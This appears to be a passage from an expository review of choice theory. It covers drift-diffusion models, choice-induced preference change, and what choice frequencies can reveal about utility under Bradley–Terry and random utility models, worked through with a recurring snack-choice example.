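Joseph Johnson and Busemeyer extended the theory to pricing. In their version, a person compares the bet with a starting sum, moves the sum up or down, and stops when neither seems better. If people start halfway between the possible payoffs, they start at £25 for Loomes and Pogrebna's $ bet but only £6 for the P bet, and are likely to stop too high for the $ bet. On this theory, people whose choices imply a high value for a bet should also state a high value for it. Loomes and Pogrebna found only weak rank correlations between the two, 0.17 for the $ bet and 0.31 for the P bet, while the values people stated for two different $ bets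 correlated at 0.92. People therefore don't seem to state a value by making a series of ordinary choices.

A preference constructed for one decision may not last. Simon (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision but returned to their starting point within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. In the notation used earlier, this looks like sampling that soon fades rather than a lasting effect of the choice.

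### The drift-diffusion model

Decision field theory is one of many models in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to choose. The simplest is the drift-diffusion model. Let E(t) be the balance of evidence for crisps over chocolate after t seconds of deciding. It starts at zero and follows

E(t) = vt + B(t),

where v is the drift, the average rate at which evidence comes in favour of crisps, and B(t) is random noise with mean 0 and variance t. Ruth takes the crisps if E reaches +a before −a, and the chocolate if it reaches −a first. The bound a is the amount of evidence she requires, so a cautious person has a larger a.

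The probability of each choice follows from the fact that e^(−2vE(t)) has no tendency to rise or fall. It starts at 1, so its average is still 1 when Ruth decides. At that point E equals a with some probability P and −a with probability 1 − P, which gives

P·e^(−2av) + (1 − P)·e^(2av) = 1.

Solving for P gives

P(crisps) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)).

For the decision time, note that the average evidence at the moment of choice is aP − a(1 − P), which simplifies to a·tanh(av). Evidence arrives at an average rate of v per second, so this must equal v times the mean decision time. Therefore

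mean decision time = (a/v)·tanh(av),

or a² when v is zero. The time an experimenter records is a little longer, because Ruth also has to see the snacks and press a key.

| Drift v | Bound a | Probability of taking the crisps | Mean decision time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 | 3.05 |

Suppose the drift is the difference between the values of the two snacks. If we multiply each value by 2a and call the result u, the choice probability becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−(u₁ − u₂))), which is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses this equivalence to connect the two models. A utility estimated from choices alone therefore mixes how much someone values an option with how cautious they are. The last two rows of the table have the same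 choice probability, although the drift in one is twice that in the other. They are distinguishable only by their decision times, so researchers also use response times to infer utility.

The equations don't specify what the evidence is. Suppose v is 0.5 and a is 1, so that Ruth takes the crisps 73% of the time. On the noise account, her brain stores a higher value for crisps but reads it imprecisely, and she makes a mistake the other 27% of the time. On the construction account, each bit of evidence is a consideration that occurs to her, such as the taste of salt or the thought of greasy fingers. There is no stored value, and v is the average direction of the considerations she would have if she kept thinking. When she takes the chocolate, it's because the considerations that occurred to her favoured it.

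Both interpretations predict the same choices and decision times, so a good fit to the drift-diffusion model or to Bradley–Terry is not evidence for either one. The construction account even allows for a kind of mistake, because someone who decides hastily may choose an option she would have rejected after more thought. Increasing a makes this less likely.

### Memory as the source of evidence

Psychologists often test the drift-diffusion model by asking people which way most of the dots in a moving cloud are going. The screen provides new evidence at every moment, so it makes sense to accumulate it. A picture of a packet of crisps provides all its information at once, so Shadlen and Shohamy (2016), in *Decision Making and Sequential Sampling from Memory*, propose that people choosing between snacks accumulate evidence from memory. Ruth, choosing between crisps and chocolate, might remember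 the last time she ate crisps, imagine eating them now, and then recall how filling chocolate is. Each of these thoughts moves the balance of evidence towards one of the snacks.

They also suggest why this takes time. The brain could retrieve several memories at once, but only a few pathways may lead to the areas that keep the running total, so memories would have to reach those areas one at a time. They describe this part of the proposal as speculative. The memories also need not be independent, since a craving for salt could bring one salty snack after another to mind.

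Some of their evidence comes from choices where people can't have a stored value. Helen Barron and colleagues asked people to choose between foods they had never tasted, such as tea jelly and an avocado milkshake. The hippocampus, a brain region essential for memory, was active during these choices. People must have worked out the value of tea jelly from what they knew of tea and jelly. But this doesn't show that they do the same for crisps, which they have eaten hundreds of times. Shadlen and Shohamy say that the role of memory in choices between familiar snacks was still unknown.

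Akram Bakkour and colleagues later studied such choices in people with damage to the hippocampus. These patients chose between snacks more slowly and less consistently than healthy people, but had less trouble judging moving dots than choosing snacks. So memory seems to matter even for choices between familiar snacks. The noise account could still explain this result, since the damage might make it harder to read a stored value.

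### Whether the brain represents value at all

In 2011, Vlaev, Chater, Stewart and Brown arranged theories of choice along a spectrum. At one end are theories in which the brain calculates a value for each option and picks the highest. At the other are theories in which it only compares options, with each other or with remembered examples, and never calculates a value. They argued that the evidence increasingly favoured comparison. For example, people's choices are sensitive to the other options on offer, which is easier to explain if people choose by comparing.

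In 2021, Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued more directly against the idea that the brain normally represents economic value, meaning a single quantity on a scale common to all goods. Many neurons become more active when an animal expects something valuable, but valuable things also attract attention and prompt action, and the neural activity might reflect these rather than value. An animal can also learn what to do in a situation without putting a value on each option, so a person who always takes the crisps at the cinema may simply have learned to do so.

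Camillo Padoa-Schioppa argues that the brain does calculate values. He and John Assad let monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices and worked out from the choices how much of one juice was worth a drop of the other. In the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes, they found neurons whose activity followed the value of one of the juices on offer, whichever side of the screen it appeared on. Shadlen and Shohamy point out that these neurons' activity doesn't reflect which juice the monkey chooses, so the neurons could be supplying evidence for a decision that happens elsewhere.

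Such correlations are open to Hayden and Niv's objection, but Padoa-Schioppa's group has also intervened in the brain. In 2020 they reported that a weak electric current in the orbitofrontal cortex made monkeys choose as if one of the juices had become more valuable, while a stronger current made their choices more erratic. These results are good evidence that activity in the area influences choices, and they are harder to explain if the neurons only respond to attention or a planned movement. They don't distinguish between the noise and construction accounts, because a neuron whose activity tracks the value of a juice could reflect either a stored value or one the brain had just computed.

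## The view that choosing changes what people value

The change account depends on choice-induced preference change, in which a chosen option gains value or a rejected one loses it. Psychologists have studied this effect since 1956, when Jack Brehm found that people who had chosen between two household appliances then rated the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower. This widening of the gap between ratings is called the spreading of alternatives. Part of it can be a selection artifact, because a choice reveals which option someone already preferred. But there are also several theories of why a choice might really change what a person values.

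### Dissonance, self-perception and coherence

The best-known theory is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. Festinger thought that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done, and try to get rid of this discomfort. Once Ruth has picked the crisps, the greasiness of crisps and the sweetness of chocolate both count against what she did. She can't undo the choice, so she changes what she thinks of the snacks.

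*A Review of Studies on the Neurocognitive Mechanism of Choice-Induced Judgment Change* (Cho, 2024) gives Festinger's measure of dissonance as the share of a person's relevant beliefs that conflict with the choice, weighted by importance. If Ruth has ten equally important thoughts about crisps and chocolate, and five count against her choice, the share is 0.5. If she had picked crisps over a stale rice cake, it might be 0.1. The theory therefore predicts that people's valuations change more after hard choices than after easy ones, and Brehm found this pattern.

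Later versions of the theory differ on why the conflict is unpleasant. Elliot Aronson thought people mind when their behaviour doesn't fit their idea of themselves. Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues think the conflict is unpleasant because it gets in the way of acting on a decision. In one of their experiments, people changed their preferences when sitting up but not when lying down, a posture that makes people less ready to act.

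Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains the change without the discomfort. We work out what other people like by watching what they do, and Bem thought we work out our own likes the same way when our feelings are unclear. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, give the example of a shopper who notices a shampoo and remembers buying it before. She assumes she had a good reason and buys it again, having forgotten that she was in a rush that day. A shopper who knew exactly how much she liked the shampoo wouldn't need to consult her past behaviour.

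The two theories often make the same predictions. In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a boring experiment was fun. Those who got $1 later described the experiment more favourably than those who got $20. Festinger could say that the $1 group had too little excuse for lying and so felt more dissonance. Bem could say that a person who praises something for only $1 probably means it.

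In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested the theories against each other by giving people a harmless pill and having them write an essay against their own opinion. People changed their opinions much less if they had been told that the pill would make them tense. This suggests that discomfort is part of the cause, because people who could blame their discomfort on the pill had less need to change their minds. The result may not apply to simple choices such as picking a snack, which are quite different from writing an essay against one's opinion.

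Other results are hard for both theories to explain. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, Nakamura and Kawabata (2013) showed people pairs of faces too briefly to recognise and asked them to pick the face they preferred. People later rated the chosen faces higher, and according to Cho this happened even when the experimenters had explained that the choices were random. A random choice is no evidence of a person's tastes, so Bem's theory doesn't explain the change. When people instead had to pick the face they liked less, their ratings didn't change, which Nakamura and Kawabata consider a problem for dissonance theory. However, only 20 people took part in that version.

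Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon explain the change by constraint satisfaction. In their model, a person's beliefs, goals and options form a network in which some elements support each other and others conflict. If Ruth starts to lean slightly towards the crisps, saltiness begins to seem more important to her, which makes her lean further towards them, and this continues until most of her thoughts favour the crisps. Holyoak and Simon found this kind of shift when people judged a fictional libel case and their views on separate legal points moved into line with their verdict. Lee and Holyoak (2024) treat choice-induced preference change as one kind of "coherence shift".

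However, if the shift happens before the choice and helps cause it, the choice didn't cause the shift. Only whatever remains afterwards because Ruth chose as she did would belong in h, the effect of past choices.

### Choosing as its own reward

A person learns from rewards by adjusting what they expect: a snack that tastes better than expected gains value. In reinforcement models of preference change, the choice itself plays the part of the reward. Ruth treats whatever she picked as if it had turned out to be the right answer. If V is the current value of an item, on a scale from 0 to 1, then after each choice

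V becomes V + α(1 − V) for the chosen item,

V becomes V + α(0 − V) for the rejected item.

Choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula with utility βV, where V is an option's value and β sets how closely choices follow values. The values change after every choice, and the learning rate α sets how far each one moves.

Suppose Ruth chooses among three snacks she has never tasted, with α = 0.2 and β = 5. All three start at 0.5. When she picks seaweed over halva, seaweed rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 and halva falls to 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. When she picks seaweed over dried squid, seaweed rises again, to 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.68.

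| After this choice | Seaweed | Halva | Squid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Seaweed over halva | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Seaweed over squid | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Squid over halva | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

If seaweed and halva now come up again, the gap between them is 0.36, and Ruth will choose seaweed with a probability of 86%, up from 50% the first time, even though she still hasn't tasted either.

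This model also predicts more change after hard choices. If the chosen item was ahead by g before the choice, the two updates together widen the gap by α(1 − g). With α = 0.2, a choice between equally valued snacks widens the gap by 0.2, but a gap of 0.6 widens by only 0.08. So more change after hard choices is not good evidence for dissonance in particular.

Zhu, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Computational modeling of choice-induced preference change*, fitted this model to the choices of 48 students. Each student saw all 105 possible pairs of 15 unfamiliar shapes once and picked the shape they preferred in each pair. Zhu and colleagues compared versions of the model in which only the chosen shape's value changed, only the rejected shape's value changed, or both did. The version in which both changed at the same rate fitted best overall and for about 60% of the students. On average,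 it gave a probability of 59% to the choice a student actually made, compared with 50% for guessing. Earlier studies based on ratings had often found a change in only one of the two items. Zhu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the two rates were equal, because in simulations the equal-rate version often fitted best even when they had generated the data with unequal rates.

A more serious problem with this evidence is that every version of the model started all the shapes at the same value, so none allowed for a student who simply found some shapes more attractive from the beginning. Such a student would keep choosing those shapes, and this would look like learning in the model. Zhu and colleagues used unfamiliar shapes to make this less likely, but they didn't fit a rival model with stable, unequal utilities. The students' ratings of the shapes at the end were also unrelated to how often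 they had chosen each one. This is puzzling on either explanation, since a liking should affect ratings whether it is learned or stable.

### Remembering the choice

Ruth may also rate crisps higher simply because she remembers choosing them and wants her answers to agree. The explanations differ most clearly on whether people need to remember what they chose for their ratings of it to rise.

| Explanation | How long the change should last | Does the person need to remember the choice? | Hard and easy choices |
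|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | Until something makes the person reconsider | Only until the discomfort has gone | More change after hard choices |
| Self-perception | As long as the person can use the choice as evidence | Yes | More change when feelings were unclear, as in many hard choices |
| Coherence | Fades soon after the decision | No | More change in hard choices, which take a bigger shift to settle |
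| Reinforcement | Until later choices reverse it | No | More change after hard choices |
| Memory for choosing | As long as the memory | Yes | No difference, unless people remember one kind better |

The evidence on memory is mixed. Cho describes several experiments from Lionel Naccache's laboratory in which people rated and chose between travel destinations. Ratings changed only for places that people correctly remembered choosing or rejecting, including among patients with memory problems. Another laboratory found the same pattern. This may be because people remember best the choices they cared about most. But in one of the Naccache experiments, only people who saw reminders of their choices during the second rating showed a clear change, which suggests that knowing what they had chosen affected how they answered.

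Matthew Lieberman and colleagues found in 2001 that patients with amnesia changed their ratings about as much as healthy people did, although they couldn't remember their choices. But that experiment used the older design, which doesn't remove the selection artifact. The artifact doesn't depend on memory, so patients with amnesia would show it too.

*A common mechanism underlying choice's influence on preference and memory* (DuBrow, Eberts and Murty, 2019) reports a different connection with memory. In the study, 54 people selected one of two screens, each marked with a Japanese character, to reveal an object they had to memorise. The more often people freely selected a character, the more their liking for it grew. When the experimenters told them which character to select, more selections led to less liking, so seeing a character and pressing its button can't alone explain the growth. Selection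 artifacts could explain some of the difference, because only the free selections reflect what people already liked.

Choosing also helped people remember the objects. People whose memory benefited more the next day tended to show a larger effect of choosing on liking, though the relationship explained only about 9% of the variation between people. This was memory for the objects, not for the choices themselves. DuBrow and colleagues think choosing engages a value-related process that strengthens both liking and memory. This fits the reinforcement explanation better than the idea that people remember their choices and try to be consistent.

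### Babies, toddlers and monkeys

If babies change their preferences after choosing, the change can't require much reasoning. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* (Silver, Stahl and colleagues, 2020) reports seven experiments with 189 babies. In the basic procedure, described by Medical Xpress (2020), a baby chose one of two toys, then chose between the rejected toy and a new one. Babies reliably picked the new toy. This preference disappeared when the researchers made the first choice for them, so the babies weren't just attracted to novelty. Silver and colleagues conclude that choices shape preferences even in people with little experience of making decisions and no well-developed idea of themselves. That would count against Aronson's version of dissonance and any version of Bem's theory in which people consciously reason about their past behaviour, but not against the reinforcement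 model, which requires neither a developed idea of oneself nor conscious reasoning.

But a baby who rejects a toy may already like it less. Having a researcher choose doesn't rule this out, because the researcher's choice doesn't reveal which toy the baby prefers. A better test is to have babies choose without seeing which toy is which. Cho reports that Silver and colleagues tried this and did not find the effect.

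Grosse Wiesmann, Kampis and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive dissonance from 2 years of age*, also used blind choices, with 200 children aged 16 to 36 months. Two-year-olds avoided an object they had rejected blindly, but one-year-olds did not. The best evidence that choosing has an effect therefore starts at about age two, so some mental development may be necessary after all. Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010), in *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice*, found the effect in four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys, who avoided a rejected item only if they seemed to have made the choice themselves. But Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, warn that other flaws make those results hard to interpret.

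### Preferences and other judgments

Similar shifts happen when people aren't judging how much they like something. In *Choice-Induced Judgment Change in Preference-Excluded Perceptual Decision Making*, Kim and Cho (2023) showed people computer-blended faces and asked them to rate how heavily blended each one looked on a seven-point scale. People then saw pairs of faces they had rated alike and chose the one that looked more blended. There was no right answer, because all the faces were blended to a similar degree. When people rated the faces again, the gap between chosen and rejected faces had grown by 0.55 points. For a control set of faces, people chose only after both ratings, so the choice couldn't affect the ratings. The gap for that set was −0.01.

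The effect was much smaller in a follow-up with patterns of dots. Kim and Cho (2024), in *Even Perceptual Judgments Change after Decision Making in Accordance with Subjective Choice*, asked 32 people to rate twice how round the patterns looked. The gap between ratings of chosen and rejected patterns grew by 0.63 points when people chose between the two rating sessions and by 0.50 when they chose after both, so choosing accounts for about 0.13 points on an eight-point scale. Ratings of chosen patterns rose, while those of rejected patterns stayed about the same.

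It makes more sense to call this a change of judgment than of preference, because someone can come to see a pattern as rounder without liking it any better. *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence* (Talluri, Urai and colleagues, 2018) may describe a related process. It found that people making perceptual and numerical decisions gave more weight to later evidence that agreed with their first choice. Judgments can still affect preferences. If choosing the crisps makes Ruth think they are crunchier, and she likes crunchy snacks, she will value them more even though her taste for crunchiness hasn't changed. But if ratings can shift when people have no preference at stake, a shift in ratings of liking isn't enough to show that utility has changed.

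### What would count as a genuine change

A genuine change in utility should last, carry over to new comparisons, and affect what people do as well as how they rate things. If Ruth's liking for crisps rises for only 15 minutes, it may change her next few choices but not tomorrow's. Even a lasting difference could come from memory, since she might take crisps over chocolate again just to repeat her earlier answer. If the crisps have gained value, she should also take them more often over a new alternative, such as cashews. She should do this when she will actually get the snack she picks, because she could raise a rating merely to seem consistent.

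The experiments with babies measured real behaviour and included a new comparison, but only over a short time. The students studied by Zhu and colleagues showed a pattern in their choices but not in their ratings. The experiments with faces and dots measured only a change in ratings.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested whether earlier choices affect new ones in an experiment with 840 people and real money. Each person first chose between a target lottery and another lottery that was obviously better or worse, assigned at random. This let the experimenters control whether people chose the target without deceiving anyone. People then chose between the target and a new lottery, with neither clearly better. They took the target almost equally often whether they had chosen or rejected it earlier.

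This is evidence against the simplest reinforcement model, in which any choice makes the chosen option more attractive. It is weaker evidence against dissonance and self-perception, because choosing an obviously better lottery causes hardly any dissonance, and people learn nothing new about their tastes from it. Testing dissonance theory requires hard choices, but if people make those choices freely, their existing preferences influence what they pick, and the selection artifact returns.

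## What choice frequencies cannot reveal

All three accounts concern unobserved quantities, and in many experiments the only evidence is how often a person picks each option. Suppose Ruth chooses between crisps and chocolate thousands of times and takes the crisps 60% of the time. That isn't enough to conclude that she likes crisps more on average.

Say that on 60% of occasions crisps are worth 1 unit more to her than chocolate. On the other 40%, when she craves something sweet, they are worth 3 units less. She always takes the snack that is worth more to her at that moment, so she takes the crisps 60% of the time. But the average difference is

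0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6,

so chocolate has the higher mean utility. A canteen manager who saw the 60% and stocked only crisps would make Ruth worse off on average. If the crisps were worth only 1 unit less on the sweet-toothed occasions, the average would be +0.2, and she would still take the crisps 60% of the time.

The noise account can describe the same choices if crisps have a stable disadvantage of 0.6 and Ruth misjudges the difference by +1.6 on 60% of occasions and by −2.4 on the rest. These errors average to zero.

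Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show in general that if the noise can have any shape as long as it averages to zero, choice frequencies never reveal which of two options has the higher utility. The frequency depends only on how often the noisy utility difference is positive, while the true difference is the mean of the noisy one and so also depends on its size. An option chosen 99% of the time can still have the lower utility, if the noisy difference is 1 unit in its favor in 99 choices out of 100 and 100 units against it in the other.

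Lopsided noise can arise naturally. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, someone chooses between $1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of $20. The utility of m dollars is m^α, where α reflects the person's varying attitude to risk and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4. The gamble has higher utility than the dollar only when α is above 1, so the person takes it 40% of the time. But the gamble's mean utility is about 0.05 higher, because its utility is at most 0.83 below the dollar's and can be as much as 2.31 above it.

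However, that result depends on the convention, built into the formula m^α, that $1 has a utility of 1 in every mood. If we rescale the utilities so that $20 always has a utility of 1, the person makes the same choices, but the gamble now has the lower mean utility, again by about 0.05. Averaging over moods makes sense only if a unit of utility means the same thing in each mood, and we can't establish that from choices.

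### What assumptions about noise buy

The usual solution is to assume that the noise is symmetric, so that it is as likely to favour the crisps by any given amount as to favour the chocolate by that amount. The mean difference in utility is then also the median, so Ruth takes the crisps more than half the time only if they have the higher mean utility. *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) describes the classical justification, which is that the errors about the two options are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint distribution. The difference between two exchangeable errors is symmetric even if each error is skewed. Exchangeability is plausible for two snacks, but not for a gamble and a sure dollar if only the gamble's value varies.

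Even if noise is symmetric, choice frequencies alone don't show how large a utility difference is, because some pairs may be noisier than others. Suppose Ruth takes crisps over cashews 80% of the time and chocolate over cashews 70% of the time. She might still like chocolate more than crisps but find it harder to compare with cashews. Normal noise would produce these frequencies if crisps were 0.5 units above cashews with a standard deviation of 0.6, and chocolate were 1 unit above cashews with a standard deviation of 1.9.

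If the noise has the same symmetric distribution for every pair, this can't happen. The higher frequency then implies the larger utility difference, so crisps must have a higher utility than chocolate, even if Ruth has never chosen between them. The choice between Paris and Rome shows how this assumption can fail.

To predict how often Ruth would choose crisps over chocolate, an analyst also has to assume a shape for the noise. If she chooses crisps over cashews 88% of the time and chocolate over cashews 73% of the time, logistic noise implies that she will choose crisps over chocolate 73% of the time. Normal noise implies 71%, and noise spread almost evenly over the relevant range implies about 65%.

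| Assumption about the noise | What choice frequencies then reveal |
|---|---|
| It averages to zero | Nothing about which option has the higher utility |
| It is also symmetric for each pair | Which option is better in each observed pair, and in pairs linked by a chain of such comparisons |
| It also has the same distribution for all pairs | Which of two options is better when each has been compared with the same third option |
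| That distribution is logistic | Differences in utility in units of the noise, and frequencies for new pairs |

Response times can replace some of these assumptions, because people tend to choose faster when the difference in utility is larger.

Assumptions about noise can also decide which theory of risky choice appears to be right. Suppose that on 80% of occasions people choose $30 for certain over an 80% chance of $40. When the experimenter divides both chances by four, people choose a 25% chance of $30 over a 20% chance of $40 on 67% of occasions. According to expected utility theory, dividing the chances by four divides the difference in utility by four. If both pairs have the same logistic noise, the theory predicts 59% for the second pair, so the 67% counts against it. But if the second pair has half as much noise, the theory predicts 67%.

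The standard example from real data is *Generalized Expected Utility, Heteroscedastic Error, and Path Dependence in Risky Choice* (Buschena and Zilberman, 2000). As Alós-Ferrer and colleagues summarise it, the data favoured alternatives to expected utility theory assuming equally variable noise for all pairs, but no theory improved on expected utility once the amount of noise could differ between pairs. However, Buschena and Zilberman (2008) published an erratum because a programming error had produced wrong numbers. Some of these affected the interpretation of the results, so the study is weak support for the point.

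The problem extends beyond that study. *Which Error Story Is Best?* (2000) points out that two leading comparisons of theories of risk, by Hey and Orme and by David Harless and Colin Camerer, made different assumptions about people's errors. Wilcox, in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, finds a further difficulty with assuming equally variable noise. Under that assumption, someone with higher estimated risk aversion isn't always more likely to choose the safer lottery.

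### What Bradley–Terry data fix

The Bradley–Terry model assumes logistic noise with the same spread for every pair. If Ruth takes option i over option j with probability p, rearranging the formula gives

uᵢ − uⱼ = ln[p / (1 − p)].

The right-hand side is called the log-odds. It is 1 for a probability of 73% and 2 for 88%.

Choices can't determine the origin of the utility scale. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe two common ways to set it: making the utilities add up to zero, or giving one option a utility of zero. They also note that the comparisons have to link all the options together. If Ruth compares snacks only with snacks and drinks only with drinks, each group has its own arbitrary origin, and her choices don't show whether she prefers crisps to lemonade.

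The data also don't separate the scale of utility from the scale of the noise. To see this, write the amount of noise as a temperature τ:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ)).

Multiplying all the utilities and the temperature τ by the same number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains, doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every difference in utility, and either one turns a probability of 90% into 75%. Suppose crisps are 2 units above chocolate for Ruth, with τ = 1, and 4 units above for her brother Sam, with τ = 2. Both take the crisps 88% of the time, so we can't tell from the frequencies whether Sam cares twice as much and is twice as noisy or is exactly like Ruth.

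An analyst can fix the scale of utility by convention, for instance by setting the temperature τ to 1. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) models how much weight each person gives to different features of an option. It makes the weights add up to 1 and then estimates τ. This gives each person a definite temperature, but it doesn't show that two people's feelings are equally strong.

Ratios of utility differences don't depend on either convention. If Ruth takes crisps over chocolate 88% of the time and chocolate over raisins 73% of the time, the first difference is twice the second, provided the model is right. These ratios help a little in detecting change. If all of Ruth's log-odds halve during a session, her preferences may have weakened or her noise may have doubled. If only the log-odds involving crisps move, a general increase in noise can't be the reason.

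The model is also testable, because it has few parameters. Ten snacks form 45 pairs, but the model has only nine free utilities to fit all 45 frequencies. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the frequencies fit the model if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop. If they are 1 for crisps over chocolate and 1 for chocolate over raisins, they must be −2 for raisins over crisps.

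Passing this test doesn't show that the utilities measure what Ruth would want on reflection. Suppose she would value seaweed 1 unit above crisps if she thought about it, but the familiar look of the crisps adds 2 units in their favour. She then takes the crisps 73% of the time, and if familiarity adds a fixed amount to each snack, the log-odds still add up to zero around every loop. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* raises the same problem for people who compare AI-written answers and habitually favour concise ones.

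### Different preferences with the same frequencies

Choice frequencies sometimes cannot even show whether someone has a consistent ordering. Birnbaum gives an example with three options, which we can apply to Ruth's snacks. Suppose she has three rankings, from best to worst, and holds each a third of the time: crisps, chocolate, raisins; chocolate, raisins, crisps; and raisins, crisps, chocolate. Each ranking is transitive, meaning that if she prefers one snack to a second and the second to a third, she also prefers the first to the third. But over many choices, she takes crisps over chocolate, chocolate over raisins and raisins over crisps, each two-thirds of the time. No set of Bradley–Terry utilities can produce this pattern, because the model requires the log-odds around the loop to add up to zero, and here they add up to 2.08.

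An experimenter might conclude that Ruth's preferences are circular, and they could be, since a person whose preferences are circular at every moment can produce the same frequencies. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) gives almost exactly this case. An experimenter could also make the opposite mistake, because someone whose preferences are usually circular can produce frequencies that look perfectly orderly.

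| Ruth's preferences over time | Crisps over chocolate | Chocolate over raisins | Raisins over crisps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three orderings above, a third of the time each | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A circle two-thirds of the time, the reverse circle a third | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Crisps, chocolate, raisins two-thirds of the time, the reverse order a third | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A circle, the reverse circle, and crisps, chocolate, raisins, a third of the time each | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

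Some researchers use a condition called the triangle inequality instead. If Ruth always has a transitive ordering, the three frequencies in each row of the table must sum to between 1 and 2, because every such ordering agrees with one or two of the three column headings. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober used this condition to argue that choices that had seemed circular in Tversky's 1969 experiment fit a mixture of transitive orderings. Birnbaum agrees that the evidence for circular preferences is weak, but points out that completely circular preferences can also satisfy the condition, as in the second row of the table. Only the pooled frequencies from Tversky's experiment survive, so no one can now check which mixture produced them.

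Response error can also break the triangle inequality when preferences are transitive. Suppose Ruth always ranks crisps above chocolate and chocolate above raisins, but makes mistakes on 10% of choices in those two pairs and on 30% of choices between raisins and crisps. She chooses crisps over chocolate 90% of the time, chocolate over raisins 90%, and raisins over crisps 30%. These frequencies add up to 2.1, which exceeds the inequality's limit of 2. Adding options doesn't solve the problem, because Birnbaum found transitive and intransitive mixtures of preferences over five options that produce the same choice frequencies on all ten pairs.

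An experimenter can sometimes tell such mixtures apart by asking each question more than once and recording which answers occur together. If Ruth keeps one ordering for a few minutes at a time, the three answers she gives then will form a circle only if she makes an error. If she instead draws a new ordering from the first row of the table for every question, a third of her sets of three answers will form a circle, even though none of her orderings does.

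### When several mixtures of orderings fit

Pairs are not the only source of frequencies, since an experimenter can also let Ruth choose from three or more snacks at once. With a finite number of options, a random utility model amounts to a probability for each possible ordering. On each occasion Ruth draws an ordering and takes the highest-ranked snack available. The mathematician H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak worked out what this implies for choices from every possible set. For an option x in a set A, they defined

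q(x, A) = Σ (−1)^(|B| − |A|) · P(x from B),

where the sum runs over every set B that contains all of A, including A itself, and |B| is the number of options in B. If the model is right, q(x, A) is the probability of drawing an ordering that places x above everything else in A but below everything outside A. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, explains that a mixture of orderings fits the frequencies only if none of these numbers is negative. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that this is also sufficient.

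With three snacks, q(crisps, {crisps, chocolate}) is how often Ruth chooses crisps when only crisps and chocolate are on offer, minus how often she chooses them when raisins are available too. If her choices come from a mixture of preference orderings, this difference equals the probability that she ranks raisins first, crisps second and chocolate third. If adding raisins raises the frequency of crisps from 60% to 65%, the difference is −5 percentage points. A probability can't be negative, so no mixture of orderings can explain her choices.

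Data that pass Falmagne's test may still fit more than one mixture of orderings. With three options the mixture is unique, but Peter Fishburn showed in 1998 that with four it may not be. Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, present his example using an apple, a banana, cherries and a dragonfruit. In the first mixture, a person ranks the fruits apple, banana, cherries, dragonfruit half the time and banana, apple, dragonfruit, cherries the other half. In the second, the person ranks them apple, banana, dragonfruit, cherries half the time and banana, apple, cherries, dragonfruit the other half. The two mixtures have no ordering in common, but they give the same choice frequencies for every possible set of these fruits.

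Both mixtures are like tossing one coin to rank the apple and the banana, and another to rank the cherries and the dragonfruit. A single choice reveals the result of at most one coin, so it can't show how the two results are related. That relationship could matter to a shop that sells fruit in bags of two. If the shop offers apple with cherries and banana with dragonfruit, one bag always contains the fruit a customer prefers from each coin's pair under the first mixture, but neither bag ever does under the second.

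Fishburn's example is one of many. Turansick shows that with four or more options, more than one mixture of orderings fits any frequencies that follow Luce's rule. So even when Luce's numbers are known exactly, they don't determine which orderings a person moves between. Ruling out some orderings in advance can make the mixture unique, but Chambers and Turansick (2024) prove in *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice* that this requires very strong assumptions. With n options, at most (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2 orderings can remain if uniqueness is to be guaranteed. That is 50 of the 120 possible orderings of five options, and fewer than 0.5% of the orderings of nine.

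Lotteries offer a better remedy, because an experimenter can vary them in small steps. Suppose Ruth follows expected utility theory, but her attitude to risk varies. Let her utility be 0 for $0, 1 for $20, and w for $10, where w can change from moment to moment. She prefers a gamble that pays $20 with probability t, and otherwise nothing, to a sure $10 whenever t is greater than w. The frequency with which she takes the gamble at t = 0.6 is therefore the probability that w is below 0.6, and varying t reveals the whole distribution of w. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that choice frequencies also determine a unique distribution of preferences when there are more prizes. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, extends this result to people who are averse to disappointment, but finds that uniqueness can fail for other departures from expected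 utility theory.

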